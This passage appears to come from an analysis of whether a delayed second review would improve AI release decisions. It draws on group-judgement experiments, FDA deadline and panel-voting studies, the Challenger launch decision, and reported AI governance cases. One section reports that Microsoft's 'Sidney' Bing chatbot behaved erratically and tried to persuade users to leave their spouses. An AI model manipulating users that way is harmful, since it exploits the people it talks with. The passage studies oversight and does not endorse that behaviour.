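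White and Antonakis reanalysed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that the instruction to look for mistakes added nothing. Herzog and Hertwig had measured each student's improvement on each of 40 questions and taken the median. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer about 20 per cent of the time, while those who had to look for mistakes almost never did. Each repeat counts as a change of zero. When a student improves on some questions and does worse on others, these zeros fall in the middle and can make the median zero, as happened for 29 of the 51 students who simply guessed again.

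White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from a typical error of about 131 years.

In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people's reluctance to change their minds is a real psychological fact and that there is no obvious reason to remove it from the measurement. They conceded that this instruction's advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. Their point about reluctance is fair, but if the students who guessed again mostly repeated the answers they couldn't improve, as White and Antonakis suggest, forcing them to change those answers would gain nothing.

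The experiment shows that the instruction stops people from repeating themselves, which matters if the danger is that a second review will become a formality. A chair could open the review by telling everyone to assume that the approval was a mistake and to write down what would explain the mistake. The reviewers would probably come up with more reasons to hold the model, but it is less certain that those reasons would be good, and some would lead to needless holds.

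### Working apart and then comparing

Groups can also alternate between working separately and looking at each other's answers. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave people in groups of three a map of 25 cities and asked them to find the shortest route that visited every city and returned to the start. Each person had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds each. Some saw the other two members' latest routes before every attempt after the first, some only on every third attempt, and some never.

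Bernstein and colleagues later ran more groups, adding a button that reloaded the player's own best route so far. The table shows how often at least one group member found the shortest possible route.

| When members saw each other's routes | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| On every attempt | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| On every third attempt | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 38.1% |

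Without the button, groups with occasional contact found the best route more often than groups with constant contact, and about as often as people who worked alone (the four-point gap could be chance). But the groups with occasional contact found better routes on average than people who worked alone, and about as good as those of groups with constant contact. People in constant contact copied each other early and tried fewer different routes, about 21 per group compared with 31 when members never saw each other's work.

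Players who were already ahead of their group also improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period apart, though they had no better route to copy. A route can be worse overall and still contain a good stretch that the leader missed. Similarly, a reviewer who reaches the wrong verdict may have noticed something the others need to know.

The reload button removed the advantage of occasional contact. People returned to their own best answer and explored less, which had much the same effect as copying somebody else's. Similarly, if second reviewers start from the approved safety report and look for edits, they will probably stay close to it. They would do better to write a fresh assessment from the test results, then compare it with the report.

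Players in Bernstein's experiment took breaks from other people but kept working on the problem. A two-week wait in which the reviewers do other jobs would not have the same effect. Players in the route problem also saw the length of every route they tried, so they could tell immediately whether a change had helped. Reviewers get no such score and may find out that they were wrong only after the launch. Bernstein and colleagues expect their results to hold only for problems that are complex enough to reward exploration but regular enough that a good part of one solution can be useful in another.

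The Delphi method, an established way of pooling expert opinion, turns this alternation into a formal procedure. Experts answer questions separately, a coordinator circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts answer again without learning who said what. For a release decision, this would let a junior tester see that somebody shares her doubt and keep the chief executive's opinion from carrying extra weight. Players in the route experiment were also anonymous to each other in every condition, so the experiment can't show how much anonymity helped.

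People may agree more in the second round only because they moved towards the summary, much as reviewers in a cascade follow earlier votes. The coordinator should therefore keep the first-round answers and ask anyone whose answer changed a lot why she changed it. If she can't name a test result or an argument, the coordinator should count her original answer.

### What people think about during a break

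Advice to take a break usually assumes that people will use it to think more clearly. Negotiators, for example, are often told to step back and look at the dispute as an outsider would. Harinck and De Dreu (2008) tested this assumption in *Take a Break! Or not?* with 70 pairs of students who played the buyer and seller of a car. Each pair had 15 minutes to agree on six issues, including the price, warranty and delivery date. The buyer cared more about the warranty and radio, and the seller about the delivery date and extras. A pair that traded these issues could jointly score 22,800 points, compared with 16,800 for splitting every issue down the middle.

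After five minutes, Harinck and De Dreu interrupted some of the pairs for three minutes. They told half of these pairs to reflect on the negotiation and decide how to continue. The others had to count backwards from 3,600 in steps of 13, which left them little chance to think about the negotiation. The pairs who had counted backwards reached better joint agreements than those who had reflected. Students who had reflected also said they negotiated more competitively after the break, so they seem to have spent it working out how to win.

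In a second experiment with 76 students, pairs who thought competitively during the break reached worse agreements than pairs who thought cooperatively, so how they thought during the break mattered more than the break itself.

*Silence is golden (2022)* found that silences of at least three seconds during negotiations were associated with more value creation, meaning deals that leave both sides better off. Telling one or both negotiators to stay silent for longer also increased value creation. A few seconds may be long enough to reflect instead of answering automatically but too short to plan a counterattack, though the study did not compare these silences with longer breaks.

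A release committee can turn into a negotiation if the product staff want to launch and the safety staff want more tests. Each side could then spend the two weeks collecting arguments for its position and return more stubborn. To prevent this, the company could give both sides the same task for the wait. For example, it could ask each side to write down which test result would change its mind about releasing the model.

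### Cooling off

Waiting alone can greatly change decisions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject very low offers anyway, apparently because the offers make them angry.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game for €10. Half of the pairs played the normal game. In the other half, the second player saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes before answering. Without the wait, nobody accepted €1 and 16 per cent accepted €2. After the wait, 66 per cent accepted €1 and 75 per cent accepted €2. Whether the questions were about favourite colours, logic puzzles or social justice made no clear difference, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the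 questions. Only 42 people in each condition had to answer an offer, and not all of them received a low one, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* reports a large internet experiment with a 24-hour wait and a less consistent result. When players divided lottery tickets for large prizes, the wait led to fewer rejections. When they divided cash, rejections were more common at first and remained so a day later. The experiment shows that a longer wait doesn't reliably produce a larger effect, or any effect, though it isn't a strict replication because the length of the wait and the setting both changed.

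There is no correct answer in the ultimatum game, so neither experiment can show that waiting improved anyone's judgement. Where waiting had an effect, it made people more willing to accept something they had objected to. Supporters of a delayed second review usually expect the wait to reduce enthusiasm for the launch, but it could also reduce alarm. A tester who is shocked by a transcript on Monday may feel calmer about it two weeks later, even if nobody has explained it. Anger over an unfair split differs from worry about a dangerous model, so this may not happen. It would still be sensible to have testers write down their objections the same day and to require a written answer to each one before the second review can close.

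### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Waiting also has to be compared with faster remedies. Janis recommended that every meeting include a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured plan whatever her own view. A company could add one to its first review immediately, without delaying the launch.

Herzog and Hertwig's instruction made each student her own devil's advocate, and the argument over their results also applies to a devil's advocate in a release review. Somebody who has to object will find an objection, but the assignment doesn't give her any knowledge that the others lack. If the missing fact is in one tester's notes and she has read only the summary, she can't supply it. Colleagues may also discount what she says because they know she is playing a part. But the role protects her, since they can't easily call her disloyal for doing her assigned job. She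 would be more useful if the company appointed her a week before the meeting and let her read the raw transcripts.

A real dissenter objects because something has convinced her, often a fact or an experience the others don't have. A company can't appoint one when everybody agrees, but it can choose second reviewers who expressed doubts about the model before the first vote, or who have worked on different kinds of risk. Real dissenters can also be wrong. *Group deliberation*, a set of course notes, describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then again in groups. When most members already had the right answer, the group got it right 79 per cent of the time, so groups lost the right answer in about a fifth of these cases. A second meeting could likewise reverse a sound decision to approve or hold a release.

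In later experiments described in the same notes, the best individuals produced more correct hypotheses than groups did, and the second-best individuals did about as well as the groups. Groups evidently don't always recognise which member to follow. In a release review, a written record of each reviewer's predictions would help a company learn over time which reviewers are worth listening to when they disagree with the rest.

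New information is probably the most important thing a second review could add. Casino visitors' second guesses were more accurate than their first in all three years, while the laboratory subjects, who had to answer without looking anything up, did worse the second time. The organisers gave the visitors no hints, but the visitors could look at the container again, talk to friends or think of a better way to count. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks differed in many other ways. A proper experiment supports having people judge separately before they confer, although it used a puzzle far removed from safety work. Prompting reviewers to look for errors has the weakest support of the three, but it would take little effort to try, and a company could test it by giving the prompt to only half of its second reviewers.

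## Field data from other safety decisions

Outsiders can study drug approvals far more closely than AI releases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its approvals and the transcripts of its advisory meetings, and doctors and patients later report harm from approved drugs. Researchers have used these records to study whether approvals made near a deadline turn out worse, and whether experts vote differently when they can't see each other's votes. Nobody assigned the deadlines or the voting rules at random, though, so other differences between the drugs or the years could explain some of the findings.

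### Approvals just before a legal deadline

Under a 1992 law, the FDA's target for reviewing a new drug application became six months for priority drugs and ten months for the rest, and the share of reviews finished on time became a measure of reviewers' performance. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, reported that approvals bunched just before these deadlines and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once they were on sale.

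Even if both findings are right, hurry may not explain them. A difficult application is more likely to use up its whole review period, so the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. A longer review might have caught their problems or missed them too.

Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA also challenged the safety finding in the same journal a few months later, and a 2017 analysis by Andreas Schick and others cast further doubt on it. Nardinelli and Lanthier worked on both, so the two criticisms aren't independent, and the agency had an obvious interest in the answer. The bunching looks better established. Carpenter and other colleagues found it again in 2012, with approvals concentrated at exactly six and ten months. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, describes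 only a "potential link" between the deadlines and the quality of decisions, which seems about right.

### The December rush

Informal deadlines, such as the end of the calendar year, avoid some of these problems. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6 per cent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Nobody requires regulators to approve a certain number of drugs by then, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

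They then counted reports of harm for drugs approved in the United States and Europe. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports. The American estimate is imprecise, ranging from no increase to about 50 per cent. The European estimate ranges from about 6 to 32 per cent. Both estimates may be less precise than these ranges suggest, because a drug that treats several diseases appears in the data once for each.

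Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month followed a similar pattern, with about 24 per cent more reports in the United States and 8 per cent more in Europe. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, the drugs approved that month also had about 10 per cent more reports each. This is what one would expect if hurry causes harm, because there is more to hurry through in a busy December.

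Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but allowing for the size of the American market did not remove the pattern.
- Regulators might leave their hardest cases until December. The drugs approved then were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, and had not spent unusually long under review.
- Companies might time risky applications to reach a tired reviewer in December. To be due then, an ordinary application would have to arrive in February and a priority one in June. Drugs submitted on that schedule did not draw more reports.

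Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving drew more reports of harm than usual in the United States but not in Europe, where nobody was rushing to finish before that holiday. Drugs approved before Lunar New Year drew no more than usual in either place. A rush to finish before holidays explains this pattern better than a general tendency for riskier drugs to come up for approval in winter. Cohen and colleagues had no reports of harm from Asia, so they couldn't check whether the Lunar New Year rush led to more harm there.

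It is odd that a rush produces approvals, since a regulator can also clear applications by rejecting them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are easy to count and praise, while the harm a drug does may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevents. Rejections also annoy companies and patients immediately. AI companies have much the same incentives, because people see a launch but not a disaster that a committee averted. However, the dates of rejections aren't public, so rejections may also have risen in December.

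This explanation makes the finding harder to apply to a delayed second review. Hurried reviewers may have overlooked warning signs, in which case more time would help. But they may instead have seen the signs and accepted more risk to improve the year's total. In that case, waiting two weeks would do little unless the second reviewer did not care about the total.

Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the damage. About 77 drugs a year are approved in December in the United States and Europe, and a typical drug receives about 1,200 reports. A 20 per cent increase would add around 18,500 reports a year. In the American data, 7.6 per cent of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. At $885,000 a life, the loss is $1.2 billion a year. Less cautious assumptions raise the estimates to 9,000 deaths and $8 billion.

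These figures assume that the rush caused all the extra reports and that the drug caused every death in them, but a report records only a suspected link. The figures also leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell whether faster review does more harm than good overall. If regulators are normally too cautious, faster review could help, but there would be no reason to limit it to December.

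### A holding tank

Cohen and colleagues end with two proposals. Regulators could cap each month's approvals at twice the monthly average for the previous eleven months. Or they could put drugs approved just before a year-end, month-end or long holiday into a "holding-tank" and review them again after the rush, for example in early January, before giving final permission.

The holding tank, which was proposed for medicines, is in effect a delayed second review. It is narrower than the rule proposed for AI because it would catch only decisions made at suspicious times. In December, it would hold about a fifth of the year's approvals. An AI company could copy it by holding only models its committee approved in the last few days before an announced launch or the end of a financial quarter. Models approved at other times would be released immediately, which would reduce needless holds.

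Nobody seems to have tried it, and it has weaknesses. A committee could escape the second review by voting a few days earlier without doing any more work. If most AI launches have an announced date, most approvals would be held for second review and the company would save little. Cohen and colleagues also don't say who should do the re-evaluation. The same reviewers would have more time in January, but they would be defending a decision they had made in December.

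### Voting in turn and voting at once

The FDA asks a panel of outside experts for advice on its hardest cases. The panel usually meets for a day, hears from the company and the agency's staff, discusses the evidence, and votes on questions such as whether the drug is safe. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member the chairman called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

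In August 2007 the FDA told its panels to vote simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and to give their reasons afterwards. The agency worried that later voters were following earlier ones, and cited Banerjee's model of herding. Since every panel switched at the same time, researchers can compare votes before and after the change.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes cast by expert panels from 1996 to 2014 on 813 questions about new drugs. Panels were unanimous on 48 per cent of the questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted at the same time. Voting in turn also made a member about 6 percentage points more likely to match the vote just before hers, after controlling for differences between questions and between members.

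Agreement alone doesn't prove herding, because experts who look at clear evidence ought to agree. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each member has a private reading of the evidence and some members also take account of earlier votes. They defined a herd vote as one the member would have cast the other way if she had ignored the earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the members took account of earlier votes, but that only about 9 per cent of votes were herd votes. Herd votes were much rarer because earlier votes often match a member's own reading or aren't one-sided enough to outweigh it.

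An average question gets about 13 votes, so 9 per cent is roughly one vote per question. One vote can turn a 12–1 result into a unanimous one, but it will seldom change which side wins. For a release committee, the main loss would probably be the record that somebody disagreed, which matters if a second group of reviewers uses the vote to decide how thorough their own review should be.

Newham and Midjord estimate that 55 per cent of temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38 per cent of regular members. An AI company that invites an outside specialist to a single release meeting should therefore ask for her opinion in writing before she hears anyone else's.

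The 9 per cent figure depends on the model, since nobody directly observed members changing their minds. Newham and Midjord's conclusion that simultaneous voting leads to more accurate advice also depends on it. They calculated this from the members' estimated behaviour and did not check which drugs later proved harmful. The advantage was largest when members' information was poor. This matters for release committees because tests for dangerous abilities are newer and less standardised than drug trials.

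An earlier study is hard to reconcile with these findings. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, the opposite of what simple herding would produce. The pattern held whether members voted simultaneously or in turn, so speaking order seemed to matter more than voting order. But the study included only meetings where at least one member dissented, so it left out any where herding was strong enough to make everyone agree.

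### Did the drugs turn out safer?

Two business-school researchers, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, then looked at what happened to the drugs, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 panel meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016. To judge the quality of the advice, it follows 215 new drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

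| What happened after approval | Panel voted in turn | Panel voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn or discontinued because it was unsafe or didn't work | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning later got one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning later got a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell even though the panels recommended a larger share of drugs after the change (72 per cent) than before it (67 per cent). In the terms used for AI releases, missed risks seem to have fallen without an obvious rise in needless holds, although nobody can observe how a rejected drug would have performed.

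However, the numbers are small, and the later drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less chance to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings suggested an increase under simultaneous voting, but it was so uncertain that it is very weak evidence.

Even the fall in new boxed warnings has another possible explanation. Before the change, 27 of the 70 drugs (39 per cent) had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 77 of 145 (53 per cent) afterwards. Chan and Markou interpret the improvement as a sign that better discussions helped the panels spot dangers earlier, and that may be right. But the FDA may also have become more willing to use the warning for reasons unconnected with voting, which would leave fewer drugs to receive one later. The agency also tightened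 its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. These influences are hard to separate because no group of panels carried on voting in turn.

### How a voting rule changes the discussion

Chan and Markou think herding is only part of the explanation. A member who knows she will hear other people's votes can stay quiet and learn their opinions at the end. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out what the others know before the vote. Knowing the voting procedure in advance may therefore change how members behave from the start of the meeting.

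The transcripts give this some support. The share of questions that mentioned a panel member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent. Quieter members took up a larger share of the discussion, and differences in how confident people sounded shrank. To estimate how widely the discussion ranged, Chan and Markou used software that places words of similar meaning close together in a mathematical space, then measured how spread out each meeting's words were. The spread grew after 2007, and they estimate that this growth accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes.

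That estimate needs some caution. The average increase in spread was about 3 per cent along each of the space's 100 dimensions, and it isn't clear what that amounts to in a meeting. A discussion with a wider vocabulary doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of relevant facts. Some drugs may also raise more varied questions and so divide the experts under any voting rule. Chan and Markou control for many features of the drug and the panel, but nobody has tested the effect of changing only the breadth of a discussion.

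Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the discussion, so some of the agreement it attributes to herding may have come from a thin discussion. The two studies disagree about the cause but lead to the same advice, which Chan and Markou summarise as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) separately supports keeping the discussion, estimating that deliberation makes the FDA's panels significantly more accurate. It also finds that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership doesn't always improve the results, so a company shouldn't assume that a given reform of its meetings will help.

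An AI company could adopt simultaneous voting without delaying a launch. It should tell members about the rule before the meeting so they can prepare for a secret vote. At OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group advises leadership and has no formal vote, members could instead submit written opinions at the same time.

The effect could be stronger or weaker in a release committee than in the FDA panels, whose members are outside experts and meet in public. Chan and Markou point out that disagreeing may be riskier in a permanent committee of colleagues, so a rule that encourages people to speak up would be more useful there. But colleagues also have long-term interests to protect, and may vote strategically in ways that an outside expert would not. People may also be less afraid to speak in a private meeting than in a public one, so the rule might help less.

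Two smaller findings go against common intuitions about who should sit on a committee. Discussions ranged more widely when members had served together, which fits Bowman's evidence that people who know each other share more. They also did so when members had larger declared conflicts of interest. Chan and Markou suggest that the FDA lets people with such conflicts serve only when they have rare expertise. Excluding every engineer who owns shares in an AI company would remove a source of bias from its safety review, but it could also exclude the person who knows why a test failed. That engineer could join the discussion without voting.

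### The agency's own second look

The panels only advise, so the FDA reviews each drug again before deciding. In Chan and Markou's data, panels recommended 233 new drugs and the FDA approved all but 18, so the second review reversed just under 8 per cent of the panels' favourable recommendations. In the imaginary company used earlier to illustrate the formal models, a second review reversed about 6 per cent of approvals when half of the reviewers' judgements overlapped and about 12 per cent when their errors were unrelated.

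The second review clearly wasn't a formality, and *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports that when the agency disagrees with its panels, it is usually being more careful. It is harder to say whether the agency was right to reject the 18 drugs, because patients never took them in large numbers and there is no record of the harm they would have done. Of the 215 drugs that passed both reviews, 11 later left the market because they were unsafe or didn't work.

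The agency is only partly independent of the panel. Its staff write some of the panel's briefing material and choose the questions it votes on, and both bodies rely on trials that the drug company ran. If a trial was too short to reveal a side effect, a second review of the results won't reveal it either. Chan and Markou give the example of the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device whose complications often appeared about ten years after surgery, although the clinical trials had followed patients for only two. Some panel members noticed that this was too short and worried about later complications, but they had no longer-term data to review.

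The panel's vote also seems to influence the FDA's decision. The agency follows about 82 per cent of majority recommendations and 97 per cent of unanimous ones. Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer found that when a larger share of the panel favoured a drug, the FDA was more likely to approve it and did so faster. Much of this is probably sensible, since a drug that every expert likes is usually a good drug. But if voting one after another created some of the unanimity, as in an informational cascade, the agency was giving extra weight to agreement that added no information. And if enthusiasm in the first review shortens the second, reviewers will spend the least time on the cases where a shared mistake is hardest to see. A fixed waiting period would at least stop a company from cutting short the second review of a model that the first reviewers liked.

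### Other ways of looking twice

Medicine has double reviews that take minutes or days. In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammogram, and a third may decide if they disagree. On hospital wards, a second nurse often checks a dose before a colleague gives it. These checks differ in how easily the second person can rely on the first. A radiologist who hasn't seen her colleague's reading must search the image herself, while a nurse who is told what a syringe contains can agree without recalculating the dose. If the reliance argument from the formal models is right, separate readings should catch more mistakes than quick confirmations. A second reviewer at an AI company could be in either position, depending on whether she starts from the test results or from a report that the model passed.

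A US Supreme Court practice looks more like Janis's second-chance meeting. Since 2014, the Court has usually considered a petition at a second conference before agreeing to hear the case. The short wait gives the same justices time to check whether anything makes the case unsuitable. If this works, the Court should dismiss fewer cases without a ruling after accepting them. Such dismissals are rare, so a drop could easily be due to chance, and a badly chosen case does far less harm than a dangerous product. The practice is a better example of how a busy group can fit a second look into its routine than of what a second look achieves.

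Some US states require a waiting period before a buyer can collect a handgun. These laws impose a delay without a review, since the buyer decides alone and no one has to reconsider the purchase. The delay is meant to let anger or despair pass. A committee that has misread a test report has a different problem, because the report will not change during the delay.

### Too few releases to count

The drug studies were possible because the FDA decides many similar cases, uses fairly stable standards, and eventually learns about many of its mistakes. It receives 100 to 150 applications a year. AI companies release far fewer frontier models, and they change their tests and thresholds between models, as OpenAI did while assessing Astra. Some faults in a model become public within days of launch, but others may never be traced, because a criminal who gets help from a model has no reason to report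 it.

Drug withdrawals fell from 8.6 to 3.4 per cent after 2007. If a delayed second review cut a company's serious mistakes by the same amount, as a share of releases, the company would need about 320 releases under the old rule and 320 under the new one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard. At ten releases a year, that would take 64 years.

Changes in how reviewers behave would show up much sooner. Detecting a fall in unanimous votes from 45 to 26 per cent, the raw change in Chan and Markou's data, would take only about 95 votes under each rule. A committee that voted on five questions for each of ten models a year would need nearly four years to collect enough votes under both rules, or somewhat longer if its answers on the same model were correlated. It would then know whether its members were disagreeing more openly, but not whether the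 models it released were safer.

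## Case reports of hurried and overruled reviews

Investigators and reporters have reconstructed, step by step, a few launch decisions in which reviews were hurried or overruled. The most detailed account is of a space shuttle launch. The AI cases are documented in less detail, and most involve OpenAI.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, questioned the people involved and reconstructed the decision almost hour by hour.

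NASA already had something close to a delayed second review. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and managers at each higher level endorsed the certificates, up to a Flight Readiness Review about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team then met a day before the planned launch to deal with anything new. For Challenger, the two reviews took place on 15 and 25 January. Neither discussed the danger to the O-rings, because the certificates didn't mention it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that engineers might argue about a risk for a day at the lowest level, but by the top review their presentation had been cut to two pages of charts and ten minutes.

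High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers in Utah hear the forecast and meet for an hour |
| 5:45 pm | They explain their worry by phone to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which runs the booster programme |
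| 8:45 pm | On a second call, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advises against launching below 53°F (12°C) |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol asks for five minutes to talk privately and takes about thirty |
| 11:00 pm | Thiokol's managers recommend the launch; a Marshall manager asks whether anyone disagrees, and nobody speaks |
| About 11:30 pm | Marshall's managers phone the head of the shuttle programme about other matters and don't mention the O-rings |
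| 5:00 am | They tell Marshall's director that Thiokol had a concern and has resolved it |
| 9:00 am | The Mission Management Team discusses ice on the launch pad, apparently without discussing the O-rings |

The engineers had suggestive evidence but no proof. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had happened at 53°F, on the coldest launch so far. But gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so someone on the call objected that temperature might not be the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that the leak in the cold had been much worse. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals' rubber springs back into shape.

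George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it. This gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that with a new temperature limit he might have to wait until April to launch. He later testified that he was objecting to the limit being introduced on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

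During the private talk, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Thiokol's most senior manager there, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

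### What the half-hour lacked

Thiokol made a worse decision when it reconsidered, but it was reconsidering a refusal, whereas a delayed second review reconsiders an approval. In the formal models, letting a second group overturn refusals increases the number of missed risks, even when both groups judge equally well.

The talk also reversed the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't notice the change until days later. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. A second review of an AI model could fail in the same way if company leaders ask testers to prove that an approved model is dangerous.

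The managers also had no new evidence about cold seals. Mason recalled one point that hadn't come across clearly before, that O-rings in tests still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. Those tests showed how much damage a seal could take, but not how slowly it would move when cold. Half an hour was too short to run a test, and the managers had just heard their main customer reject their advice. The Commission concluded that they reversed that advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him.

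The value of a second review after the 11 pm approval would have depended on what Thiokol and Marshall told the reviewers. The people at the 9 am meeting had the authority to stop the launch and met ten hours after the argument, but they didn't know it had taken place. Mulloy testified that he hadn't told the programme's head because the launch broke no written limit and the matter had been resolved at his own level. By that reasoning, almost no disagreement would reach a second group of reviewers, because the first group would already have resolved it. A company could prevent this by requiring the first committee to pass on every objection, including those it considers answered.

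The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known that was the limit. Marshall's director said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Both said this after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else, but it is still plausible that one of them would have waited a day.

Waiting could also have saved the crew without any review, because the weather would probably have warmed up, although the faulty joint would still have been there on the next cold morning. The benefit of waiting for warmer weather has no close parallel in AI, because a model that can help someone make a weapon will be just as able to do so two weeks later.

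### Six extra reviews that approved the seals

After years in the archives, Vaughan concluded that the people involved in the Challenger disaster had mostly followed NASA's rules, which makes it a less clear case of reckless management than it first appears. She had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

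Vaughan's best example is the launch constraint that NASA placed on the boosters in 1985 after a mission with serious O-ring damage. Mulloy waived it before each of the next six flights. The Commission thought the waivers had come at the expense of safety, and noted that top officials didn't know about them. Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA was a way to make sure a part got an extra review. A waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had done that review.

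In Vaughan's account, NASA reviewed a known fault before every flight and approved it every time. Engineers and managers treated each safe return as evidence for the next approval, so they gradually accepted more damage as normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. It is a worse problem for a delayed second review than dishonest managers would be, because an AI company that reviewed the same weakness in one model after another could also get used to it. New reviewers would help only if they hadn't already learned from their colleagues that the weakness was acceptable.

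Social scientists had explained Challenger as groupthink, and that explanation prevailed until Vaughan published her book in 1996, according to Astronomy. It fits some of the facts. When the Marshall manager asked for disagreement at 11 pm, he took silence for consent, which is one of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink. But Thompson and Boisjoly had already voiced their doubts vividly, so if the same managers had held a second-chance meeting, they would probably have heard the same argument and overruled it again.

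### A trial in India without approval

The oldest AI case dates from 2022. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment, and that they had used this process for GPT-4.

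In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without telling them or getting the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft denied the story and later confirmed it. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board of directors, learned of the test only informally. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker's investigation.

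The trial may have produced a warning that nobody acted on. In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in India, and its faults were already evident, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. When Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing more widely the following February, the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and the company limited conversations to five turns. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Microsoft confirmed in March that the preview had been running on GPT-4. The country, year and product all suggest that "Sidney" was the unapproved trial, but none of these reports establishes this.

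A delayed second review would not have stopped the trial, because there was no first approval to review. Stopping it would have required a technical control, such as a code that only the board could issue and that the company needed to connect a model to a public product. A second review could have been more useful for the February launch, about three months after the trial, because a reviewer who asked for the results of every earlier trial might have found the complaints from India.

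### Squeezed testing at OpenAI

The second older case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing whether a model could cause a catastrophe. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, three people who feared retaliation if named said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet it. The article also reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and that testers fitted all of the tests into one week despite complaints from staff.

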